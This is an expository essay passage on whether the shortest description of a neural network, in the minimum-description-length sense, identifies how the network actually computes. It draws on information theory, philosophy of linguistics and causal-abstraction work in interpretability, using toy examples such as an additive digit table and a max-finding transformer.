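# Minimum description length as a guide to how neural networks compute

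## Description length and the networks it is applied to

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing, among rival explanations of the same data, the one that gives the shortest full description of the data, measured in bits. The full description includes the explanation itself and any details of the data that the explanation doesn't capture. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed the principle in a series of papers that began in 1978. It is usually used in statistics, for questions such as how many terms a fitted curve should have.

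Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks. A trained network is a long list of numbers that no person wrote, and its builders generally do not know what the numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of how a model computes its output, rather than of inputs and outputs alone. Such work tends to produce several candidate descriptions of one network, and many of its methods select the shortest adequate one. They assume that this description is likely to identify the mechanism, meaning the part of the computation that does a distinguishable job and causes the output in the way described. It is far from obvious whether that assumption is a good one.

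### Inside a small network

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by repeatedly multiplying and adding, with a simple fixed function applied in between. Training sets the multipliers, called parameters or weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change from one input to the next.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. For example, the first could be 1 when a sentence is in French, and the second could be 1 when the sentence mentions a dog. Properties of the input that a network represents are called features. This network has two features but only one hidden number, h, to represent them. It multiplies the French input by 1 and the dog input by −1 and adds the results, so h is 1 if only the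 French input is 1, −1 if only the dog input is 1, and 0 if neither is. The French output is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise; the dog output is −h when h is negative and 0 otherwise. This works for three of the four possible inputs, but a French sentence that mentions a dog gives h = 1 − 1 = 0, so both outputs are 0 and neither feature is detected.

That failure results from superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. It is uncommon when features are rare. If each property turns up independently in one sentence out of twenty, both turn up together in one out of four hundred. If h represented only French, the features would not clash, but the network would miss every dog, and its expected squared error would be 0.05 per sentence, compared with 0.005 when the two features share h. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations.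 Here the space is a single line, and the two features point in opposite directions along it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the idea in small models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. If it holds in large networks, a single activation may represent more than one thing, and interpreting activations one at a time will mislead.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that, according to some researcher, carries out one behaviour. The dog circuit above consists of the dog input, the weight −1, the hidden number and the dog output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes circuit analysis as a search for minimal subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, so a preference for brevity is part of the method. Ablation means removing or weakening a part to see what changes. Setting the weight −1 to zero stops the network from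 ever reporting a dog, which is good evidence that the weight belongs to the dog circuit. As a side effect, the network also recognises French sentences about dogs as French, which it could not do before.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, lists ablation among the tests of a mechanistic hypothesis and adds that a mechanistic explanation always holds relative to a behaviour and a range of examples. The range matters for the toy network because the description "it reports both properties correctly" is flawless on a collection of sentences that includes no French ones about dogs.

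### Bits, probabilities and the two-part code

Description length is measured in bits. Specifying one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits, so one option in four takes two bits and a decimal digit takes about 3.32. When some options are more common than others, giving the common ones shorter codewords makes the average description shorter. Gallistel's *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, a short column for psychologists, gives the example of Morse code, in which e, the most frequent letter in English, is a single dot. The best length for an outcome of probability P is −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability one half takes one bit and an outcome with probability one eighth takes three.

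The logarithm comes from how codewords divide up the available strings. If codewords follow one another without gaps, none can be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one ends. A codeword of L bits therefore uses up a share 2^−L of all available strings. If a is coded as 0, b as 10 and c as 11, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and nothing is left for a fourth letter. Shares that add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities, so every such code corresponds to a probability distribution, and vice versa. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the standard introduction.

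Short descriptions are therefore scarce. Grünwald calculates that, for any code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a string of random coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Compression is informative because data that shrink a lot are very unlikely to have been patternless. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who has already seen the data can invent a code in which that exact string has the codeword 1.

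MDL in its original form uses a two-part code. One part states a hypothesis H, the other states the data D with the help of H, and the best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L stands for length in bits. Take a scatter of points and a choice of curves. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations to write down. A curve with as many coefficients as there are points passes through them all, leaves nothing to correct, and costs a great deal to state. The minimum usually lies at some modest curve with small errors. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the second part is −log₂ P(D|H).

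Both parts of the description length apply naturally to a network. A classifier typically assigns a probability to each possible label, and the standard training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this loss is a code length, so ordinary training already reduces L(D|H). The other part, L(H), requires a code for the weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, write each weight as a fraction and encode the sign, the numerator and the denominator. Their scheme uses 13 bits for a weight of 2/5 and 41 bits for a weight of 351/1000, which is smaller but much more specific. Other schemes would give other lengths, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) warns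 that the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the workable substitute

One could try to avoid choosing a scheme by describing data in a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The pattern 0001 repeated 2,500 times is 10,000 bits long, but a one-line loop can print it. A sequence of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the sequence itself. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently developed this idea in the 1960s and proved that changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The constant hardly matters for long data, but it can decide the outcome when the data are short.

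More seriously, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Running every program, shortest first, until one prints the data doesn't work, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. No other method can work either. Suppose a program could return the complexity of any string. A slightly larger program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above, say, a trillion bits. If the larger program were itself shorter than a trillion bits, it would be a description of that string shorter than the string's complexity allows, which is a contradiction.

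Rissanen's MDL replaces general-purpose programs with a weaker language, such as that of polynomials or of networks with fractional weights, so that description length can be computed. The weaker language misses some patterns. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a code built for polynomials cannot compress them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) accordingly call MDL a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. In practice, then, "the shortest description" means the shortest in some chosen language, and very often only the shortest anyone has found.

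### A table of a hundred digits

A function that takes two digits, i and j, and returns a single digit has 100 possible pairs of inputs. Someone who sees no pattern in the outputs can write them all in a table, which takes 100 × log₂(10), or about 332, bits.

Now suppose every output equals a(i) + b(j) mod 10, where a and b are two lists of ten digits and "mod 10" means that only the last digit of the sum counts. If a(3) is 7 and b(8) is 5, the output for the pair (3, 8) is 2. The two lists take 20 × log₂(10), or about 66 bits. Stating the rule for combining them takes more bits, and 20 is a reasonable assumption, so the total is about 86 bits. The second part of the code, L(D|H), is zero because the rule gives every entry correctly. If a few entries broke the rule, the second part would list them.

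The rule saves about 246 bits. By the counting argument above, the probability that a table of random digits would allow a saving that large is below 2^−245, so this table almost certainly has an additive structure.

The same table illustrates online coding, also called prequential coding, which measures a learner's description length without encoding its parameters. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, the same training procedure and the same inputs. The sender encodes the first output using the model's current prediction, both train their copies on that output, and they repeat this for each later output. The code length of each output is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it before training on it. At the end the receiver has the trained model, although the sender never transmitted its parameters. A learner limited to additive rules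 needs about 63 bits for the 19 entries in the first row and first column of the table, and can then predict the other 81 with no further bits. A learner that only memorises can't predict new entries, so it needs all 332 bits.

The two lists have 20 digits, but 19 are enough because one is redundant. Adding 1 to every number in a and subtracting 1 from every number in b (both mod 10) leaves the table unchanged. There are ten such pairs of lists, all equally long, and they cannot be distinguished by their outputs.

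All these codes are lossless, meaning that the receiver recovers the data exactly, and Grünwald's version of MDL allows only lossless codes. A lossy code lets the receiver rebuild the data only approximately, within an agreed error. The French-and-dog network is lossy in this sense because it maps four input patterns to three values of h. The length of a lossy description means little unless the error is given with it. Appending the corrections makes the description lossless again but adds bits to its length.

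### Three claims that are often run together

One claim is that training tends to produce simple functions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model this as two-part compression. Each candidate predictor requires a fixed number of bits to describe it, plus further bits for each training example to correct its errors. A simple, crude predictor gives the shortest total when there are few examples, but with enough data a more complex one makes up for its longer description by being more accurate. So even on this account, the favoured function depends on the amount of data. The general claim is also uncertain. Large networks have enough capacity to memorise their training sets, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a matter of debate whether Occam's razor applies to them at all.

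Another claim is that people find short explanations easier to understand. Gallistel offers some support for this, recalling a colleague's complaint that a theory was harder to remember than the results it explained. But short descriptions can also be unreadable, as compressed computer files are. Interpretability methods often look for sparse descriptions, in which only a few parts are active at a time, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether sparsity is the right proxy for interpretability.

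The disputed claim is that the shortest description is the mechanism. It does not follow from the other two claims. Training might well favour the additive function and still produce a network that computes it from a table, because favouring a function does not determine how the network computes it. A description might also be easy to read but not match how the network works.

The claim does not follow from MDL itself either. Grünwald denies that MDL treats simple models as more likely to be true. He describes it as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Rissanen went further and declined to assume that the data came from any true distribution. A statistician who has only the data can accept this, but someone studying a trained network also has the system that produced the data, and there is a fact about what that system computes to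 reach its answers. Grünwald does ask, as a sanity check, that MDL find the true distribution when it is among the candidates and there is plenty of data. This check does not help choose between the table and the rule, because they agree on all hundred inputs.

The ten-by-ten example cannot settle the dispute, because a network could implement either description. One network might have a hundred hidden units, each active for a single pair of inputs and connected to the right digit. Another might store the two lists in its weights and add. Both give the same outputs, but ablating one unit in the first network makes one answer wrong, while erasing a(3) in the second makes up to ten wrong. The figures of 332 and 86 bits describe the table of outputs, so they are the same whichever network produced it.

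## What it means for a network to really use a description

A network that stores a hundred digits and a network that adds numbers from two lists can give the same hundred answers. Only the second one adds, but it is hard to say what makes that true. Linguists and philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. They ask whether a grammar has psychological reality, meaning that its rules operate inside the speaker and do not merely fit what the speaker says.

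### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English that allow the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from a grammar in the style of the Latin grammarians, boys at another learn it from a more streamlined one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it, because guiding "is a matter of cause and effect".

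For Quine, a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. Native speakers mostly cannot state the rules of English, so on his view those rules do not guide them. Noam Chomsky, the linguist Quine was criticising, held that rules can guide speakers who have never formulated them, and that one of two equivalent grammars can therefore be right and the other wrong. Quine allowed that this might make sense, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct does not help, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. Quine suggested that the difference might show up in the transformations or inferences that speakers are disposed to make.

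Quine also considered the argument that any alternative to the best grammar would be so complicated that all speakers must be using the best one. He replied that linguists can then keep choosing the simplest grammar that yields the right sentences, and the further claim about speakers' minds adds nothing. This reply assumes that no speaker could be using the complicated alternative. The assumption is reasonable for a language with infinitely many sentences, at least when the alternative is an endless list. But a network with a hundred possible inputs can use a list, so the claim that it uses the short rule could be false.

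In *Reflections on Language* (1975) and *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky answered that Quine was holding linguistics to a standard that no science meets. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, and when two theories agree on one kind of evidence, researchers should look for another kind. Facts about other constructions, other languages and the way children learn might all favour one division of ABC. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that this answer succeeds. King disagrees, and prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules by which speakers process them. A grammar could then be a true theory of English even if no speaker processed sentences by its rules.

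Quine's demand for evidence is easier to meet for networks than for speakers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that researchers can observe and alter anything inside a network, as far as computing power allows. They do not have to infer causes from behaviour alone.

### Chomsky's simplicity measure

Chomsky treated simplicity as evidence about the mind because of how he thought children learn language. A child hears a limited sample of sentences, which many grammars would allow. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky proposed that children have an innate measure that ranks these grammars, roughly by how few symbols they need, and that children adopt the highest-ranked one.

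One of Chomsky's examples is the English auxiliary, which he analyses as a tense followed by three optional elements in a fixed order: a modal such as "will", the perfect "have" and the progressive "be". Separate rules for the eight combinations contain twenty symbols. If parentheses mark the optional elements, a single rule with four symbols covers them all. In a hypothetical language where the same elements rotate, so that the tense can move to the end, then the modal after it, and so on, parentheses would not help, but a notation with a special sign for rotation would shorten the rules considerably. Chomsky concluded that the choice of abbreviations is a factual hypothesis about which patterns count as real generalisations for a language learner, and that no general idea of elegance can settle it.

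This is a better argument than an appeal to elegance, but the shortest grammar is a good guess at the speaker's grammar only if learners prefer short grammars and the linguist counts symbols in the same notation as the learner. A researcher who measures descriptions of a network in a code chosen for convenience has not shown that either condition holds for the network.

### Evans's hundred sentences

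Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) reduces the dispute to a language with a hundred sentences. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out the example and then criticizes Evans's interpretation of it. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and each sentence joins one predicate to one name. If a denotes John and F applies to bald things, then Fa is true when John is bald.

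One theory of this language lists a hundred axioms, each giving the truth condition of one sentence. A compositional theory needs only twenty-one. Ten axioms say what the names denote, ten say what the predicates apply to, and the last says that a sentence is true if the object its name denotes satisfies its predicate. Both theories yield the same hundred truth conditions. The name and predicate axioms correspond to the two lists of ten digits in the example of the table of a hundred digits, and the twenty-first axiom corresponds to the instruction to add.

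Evans wanted to say that a speaker could tacitly know the compositional theory rather than the list, but he denied that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. A rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick has a single disposition. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, for example to protect a family or to murder a rival. A speaker's grasp of what the term a denotes resembles the rat's disposition, because its only use is in interpreting sentences that contain a. Evans therefore took the axioms to describe dispositions, by which he meant underlying states that cause the behaviour. A network can use a rule in this sense without believing anything.

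On this reading, the theories differ about what is inside the speaker. The list implies a hundred separate states, while the compositional theory implies twenty. In the compositional theory, understanding any one sentence involves two of these states, and each state contributes to ten sentences. Evans thought that neurophysiology could in principle decide between the theories, and that there could be good evidence well before it did.

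Some of the evidence would come from how speakers learn, lose and revise meanings. If a speaker who has met a and F in other sentences understands Fa on first hearing, that favours the compositional theory, because a speaker with a hundred separate states would have to acquire each one. If illness or forgetting usually removes a speaker's understanding of all the sentences containing a at once, a single state was probably responsible for that understanding. A speaker who learns that a really denotes Harry, and immediately reinterprets ten sentences, seems to have changed one state rather than ten.

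None of this evidence is conclusive. A speaker could work out the meanings of all hundred sentences from their parts and then memorise the results. Their learning would look compositional, although they now rely on a list. Patterns of loss can mislead too, because a brain might store ten separate states side by side, where one injury would destroy them all. The evidence is strongest when the different kinds agree.

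### Davies's causal criterion

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general criterion. Budding (2025) quotes Davies's 1990 version in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern shared by several input–output pairs if some component of the system "operates as a causal common factor" in producing all of them. In Budding's example, a network completes various sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The network is systematic relative to the fact that the tower is in Paris if one internal process is responsible for all those completions, but not if it has memorised each sentence separately.

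Budding presents this as an answer to Quine. Two such networks may behave identically, but changing the common factor in one changes all its answers about the tower, while changing a memorised pair in the other changes only one answer. Davies's criterion also requires less than Quine's notion of guidance, because the network does not have to state the rule or store it as a sentence.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. He thought that inputs with a common meaning must share some property that sends them to the same process, but networks represent a word slightly differently in each context. For example, they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that inputs with similar meanings need only have similar activations, and cites experiments in which an edit to one stored fact carried over to paraphrases. She rightly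 calls this evidence preliminary. Inputs can have similar activations without passing through the same process, and Budding accepts that it is difficult to confirm that the processing is identical.

A causal criterion can distinguish between compositional theories that look like trivial variants of each other. Davies's 1987 paper on Evans is subtitled "Can a Five per cent Difference Matter?", and the five per cent is the twenty-first axiom. One can drop that axiom by building composition into the predicates, so that under the axiom for F, any sentence joining F to a name is true if the named object is bald. This leaves twenty axioms. A network could realise the two theories differently. One network might look up a(i) and b(j) and send both to a single adding circuit, while another might have ten adding circuits, one for each value of i. Breaking the single circuit would put all hundred answers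 at risk, whereas breaking one of the ten would affect only ten answers. The theory with fewer axioms is longer in bits, because it repeats the instruction for combining names and predicates ten times.

### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that data about learning and loss would be highly significant, but denies that they would support the compositional theory. One could keep the list of a hundred axioms and add some causal hypotheses, such as that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing the name "a". The expanded list would then predict the same pattern of learning and loss. Wright therefore asks why anyone should adopt axioms about what names denote if the aim is only to describe causes.

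The objection is fair when the evidence shows only which sentences hold or fail together. Similarly, if erasing a component of a network makes ten answers wrong, that does not establish what the component encodes. More precise changes partly answer the objection. If a network stores a(3) as 7 and someone changes it to 8, the additive rule predicts that all ten answers in that row will rise by one, with 9 becoming 0. A list of answers does not predict this, even with a note that these ten have a common cause.

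Wright also noticed that Evans spoke of twenty states, although the theory has twenty-one axioms. The dispositions Evans assigns to names and predicates already ensure that the speaker combines them correctly, so nothing is left for the twenty-first axiom, the compositional one, to describe. Yet the theory would be useless without that axiom, so Wright inferred that Evans had not satisfactorily interpreted the axioms.

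A related complaint is that Evans defines the dispositions in terms of one another. Knowing what the name a denotes is a disposition to judge sentences correctly given knowledge of their predicates, and knowing what the predicate F applies to is a disposition to judge them correctly given knowledge of their names. Wright grants that understanding a word may really be like this, but he wants a better account of the disposition. The table of digits has a similar but harmless circularity. Ten different pairs of lists give the same answers, so an entry in one list is significant only in combination with the other list. The ten pairs describe the same parts and dependencies with different labels. Asking which of the ten the network really uses would be a mistake, but there may still be a fact about whether it adds.

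Wright proposed that to understand how homing pigeons find their way, one could write a program that does it using only the information available to a pigeon, and then investigate whether pigeons embody that program. His requirement is looser than Evans's, because he saw no reason why each item in the program should correspond to exactly one state of the bird. He admitted that somebody still had to explain what it means for a system to "embody" information.

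### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the standard argument that no test of behaviour, however good, could settle the question. There are finitely many possible typed conversations lasting at most an hour, so in principle programmers could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible and store the list in a machine. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

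Nobody could build this machine, because ten thousand keystrokes on a thirty-key keyboard allow about 10^14,771 different sequences, and even a tiny fraction of them would not fit in the universe. Block replied that his argument only requires the machine to be conceivable. That is enough for an argument about the definition of intelligence, but an actual network's size is evidence about what it does. A complete table for adding two twenty-digit numbers would take more than 10^41 bits, while a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If such a network correctly adds any two twenty-digit numbers, it isn't using a complete table.

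This is one of the few cases where we can learn something about the inside of a network just by counting bits. But the count only rules out the table. Many other procedures would fit in the available space, including some that combine rules with stored cases.

### How closely the parts must match

If matching a network's behaviour is not enough, a description must also match something inside the network, and the level of detail matters. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level specifies the physical machinery. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places a network's matrix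 multiplications and hardware at the implementation level. It counts an explanation as faithful only if the explanation matches the network's algorithm as well as its outputs.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took the same view of psychology in 1988. In a passage quoted in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), they wrote that only the algorithm and its representations belong to a psychological hypothesis, and that the details of how the algorithm is implemented are irrelevant. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against moving too quickly from one level to another. People may behave as if they were applying the rules of logic or probability without those rules operating in their heads. The rules may correctly describe the problem people are solving, while a quite different mechanism solves it nearly as well, in which case the rules would,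 in Quine's terms, fit people's behaviour without guiding it.

Christopher Peacocke thought Marr had left a gap between the computational and algorithmic levels. In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986) he introduced "level 1.5", which specifies the information an algorithm draws on but not its steps. For instance, one program could produce the table of digits by looking up a(3) and b(8) and adding them in binary. Another could start at a(3) on a circle of ten points and move b(8) places around it. These are different algorithms, but both draw on the two lists. A program that reads answers from the full table differs from them at level 1.5, because it draws on a hundred separate pieces of information.

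Description length is probably most informative at this level. The 86 bits count the two lists and a rule for combining them, regardless of how many steps the addition takes or the order in which the network performs them. So a short description may correctly identify the information a network uses even if it gets the algorithm wrong, and finding that the network adds in an unexpected way does not show that it uses a table.

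Geiger and colleagues define the match more exactly by treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models, that is, sets of variables with a function that determines each variable from others. The network implements the algorithm if we can re-express the network's internal numbers and group them into larger variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

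The main example from Geiger and others is the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network built by hand, one hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. The two units are equal exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so together they represent whether the pair matches. In a network trained on the task, Geiger and others found no set of hidden units that did this, but after rotating the coordinates used to describe the activations, they found a set of the new coordinates that did.

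Rotation seems harmless, but allowing any re-expression is harder to justify, as a second circuit from the same work shows. This circuit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also compares the first two objects, but doesn't use the result. Combining that unused result with the final answer recovers the missing comparison of the other two objects. Under that re-expression, the circuit becomes the natural algorithm, including its intermediate comparisons. But to "change" the first comparison, a researcher has to replace the function that computes the final answer.

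Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued, in 1988 and 1992 respectively, that under a loose enough definition, practically any physical system implements practically any computation. Geiger and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this problem, but they accept that their account depends on which re-expressions are allowed. Most interpretability research allows only linear ones, such as rotations. This works well in many cases, although other researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a way no linear re-expression captures. A natural approach under MDL is to count the bits needed to specify the re-expression as well as the description, so that a short algorithm saves nothing if it matches the network only through an enormous re-expression.

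### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that compressibility is part of what makes a pattern real. On this view, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A five-cell shape called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen without calculating each cell, though the prediction may be wrong if the glider hits something. On a large enough grid, one could build a computer that plays chess and predict the cells by working out what a good chess player would do, which would take far less effort than calculating each cell. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in the same way, as patterns that make behaviour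 predictable, and he called this position mild realism.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) comes close to this idea for neural networks. A network's complete sequence of matrices is arguably already an algorithm, but it is hardly intelligible. If a much shorter algorithmic description existed, the network would therefore be explainable in a strong sense.

Realists reply that several patterns can compress the same data, and they cannot all be the mechanism. For example, 900 black or white dots take 900 bits to copy. One pattern takes 400 bits to state and gets 90 per cent of the dots right, and listing its errors takes about 422 more. Another takes only 29 bits to state but gets 70 per cent right, and listing its errors takes about 793. Both descriptions total about 822 bits, so they compress the dots equally well. Dennett anticipated such ties and accepted that two observers might attribute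 different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them right.

Dennett's view may be correct for belief, but it is much less attractive for networks, because there is often a deeper fact about which description a network uses. The network that stores a hundred digits and the network that adds will respond differently to damage. A follower of Dennett can agree if the data to be compressed include what happens inside the network and what happens when researchers interfere with it. The 86-bit rule is a real pattern in the outputs of both networks, but in the internal workings of only the one that adds. Much of the disagreement between Dennett and his realist critics is then about which data to include.

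In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels contains the real mechanism, and which level is useful depends on what a researcher wants to predict or control.

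Pluralists are right that a network can have many true descriptions at different levels, but they contrast these descriptions too sharply with real structure. Descriptions of a cell and of its molecules can both be true because the cell consists of the molecules. But the table and the additive rule can't both be true of the network, because they make incompatible predictions about what will happen if someone erases a(3). A decomposition that reliably predicts the effects of interventions has got something right about the causes of the network's behaviour.

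It is harder to decide which algorithm a network uses when it makes errors. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for comparing pairs except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. Strictly, it implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. It is still natural to say that the network follows the simple algorithm and has made a mistake, but this means preferring the simpler, less accurate description. They suggest that attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions overall. A two-part code builds in the same preference, since it can encode the simple algorithm and list the exception as a correction, but this does not establish that the network itself is divided into an algorithm and an exception.

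### Choosing a standard

The weakest standard is behavioural faithfulness, which requires the description to give the same outputs as the network. This is enough for someone who wants to replace a network on a known range of inputs with a program that uses less compute. By this standard, the table and the rule are equally correct descriptions of both networks, and the rule is preferable only because it is shorter.

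Mechanistic faithfulness requires the parts and steps of a description to correspond to those that cause the network's outputs. Anyone who wants to edit a network or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs has good reason to insist on this. The standard is incomplete unless it specifies how finely the parts must match, for example at level 1.5 or at the level of the algorithm, and which re-expressions of the activations are allowed.

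A third option is to require only a useful pattern, meaning a description that compresses what researchers observe and predicts it well enough for their purposes. This standard allows errors that strict mechanistic faithfulness does not, and it can be sensible for a network too large to describe exactly. Its weakness is that it already includes brevity. If a real mechanism is defined as whatever gives a short and predictive description, the claim that the shortest description is the mechanism is close to a tautology. Experiments could refute that claim only if the standard is causal.

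## Choosing what to describe and in what code

A causal standard lets an experiment refute a short description. But a researcher first has to decide what to describe and how to count the bits. The candidates include the function from inputs to outputs, the weights, the activations on some dataset, the computation on each input, and a proof about the network's behaviour. The best description of one of these can be useless for another.

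In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a network small enough that all five can be compared. It takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head scores every number in the sequence, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines information from the numbers in proportion to their shares.

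The researchers trained 151 copies of the network from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent. Inspecting the weights suggested a simple method, in which the head gives larger numbers higher scores and the network then copies whatever the head attends to most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40 and the others are much smaller, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest.

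### The function and the weights

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. At 6 bits per answer, a complete table of outputs takes about 101 million bits. The description "output the largest number" takes only a few dozen bits, but it describes the task rather than the network. A copy with average accuracy gets about 13,400 sequences wrong, and if those errors follow no pattern, listing them along with the network's wrong answers takes about 238,000 bits. The network has 8,320 weights, which take 266,240 bits at 32 bits each. An exact description of the function may therefore be almost as long as the network itself, and only a description that ignores the errors can be as short as a few dozen bits.

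A commenter on Lee Sharkey's post *Sparsify: A Mechanistic Interpretability Research Agenda* raised the same worry on a larger scale, arguing that a full explanation of a network's behaviour should be about as large as the network. For a ten-terabyte network, that means a manual as long as ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it a hundredfold, which would still leave a hundred thousand copies.

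Another commenter, Erik, thought that the shortest program that performs as well as a given network probably looks nothing like a neural network. If he is right, compressing the function well can lead a researcher further from the mechanism the network uses.

Describing the weights avoids this problem, because the weights determine how the network computes. But an exact description also includes details that have no effect on the output. In the network above, part of each attention score depends on a number's position in the sequence. A lossless code for the weights has to record this part, even though average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent when Gross and colleagues set it to zero.

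### The training program

The weights may also have a short description that doesn't help explain how the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand that code and teach it to students. But nobody could explain how the trained network's millions of weights distinguish cats from dogs, even though anyone could inspect every weight.

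A receiver can reproduce a network's final weights from the training program, the data and the random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, provided that the computer does the arithmetic in the same way each time. The program, data and seed are therefore a complete description of the weights. For the network that finds the largest number, this description is short, because a few lines of code can generate the training examples, which are random sequences labelled with their largest members. A program of a hundred lines of fifty characters takes 40,000 bits, against 266,240 for the weights. Once the receiver has the program, identifying one of the 151 copies of the network takes fewer than eight more bits.

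That description is lossless and probably close to the shortest possible, but it contains nothing about attending to larger numbers. It would look much the same if the network used a completely different method. If one seed produced a network that stores a list of answers and another produced one that calculates them, the two descriptions would differ by a few bits in the seed, and nobody could tell from those bits which network was which.

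The argument is weaker for networks trained on real-world data. A collection of photographs usually takes far more storage than the weights of a network trained on it, so a description that includes the photographs is longer than a plain list of weights. The training program is the shorter description only if the data are easy to generate or the receiver already has them. Lillicrap and Kording stress that most of the information in a working model comes from its data. Their example is the facts people know about balloons, which no short rule generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones.

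Lillicrap and Kording accept that the training code omits the mechanism. They recommend studying architectures, objectives and learning rules because knowing these lets people build and alter networks for many tasks, and they suggest that neuroscientists should similarly ask how brains learn. This is sensible advice, but someone who has one trained network can't tell from the training code whether it will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Lillicrap and Kording also propose a demanding test for a description of the finished network, which is that it should be good enough to let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it.

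### Languages with convenient primitives

The training code fits in a hundred lines partly because it calls software libraries many times that length. Counting the libraries would make the description much longer, while leaving them out amounts to choosing a language in which "train a transformer" is close to a basic instruction.

The choice of programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for a single finite object that constant can be as large as the lengths being compared. Suppose we change any general-purpose language so that the program 0 prints one particular table of a hundred random digits, and every old program works if it has a 1 in front. The new language can do everything the old one could, and each old program is only one bit longer. But the table, which used to take about 332 bits, now takes one, so the constant here is roughly 331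 bits.

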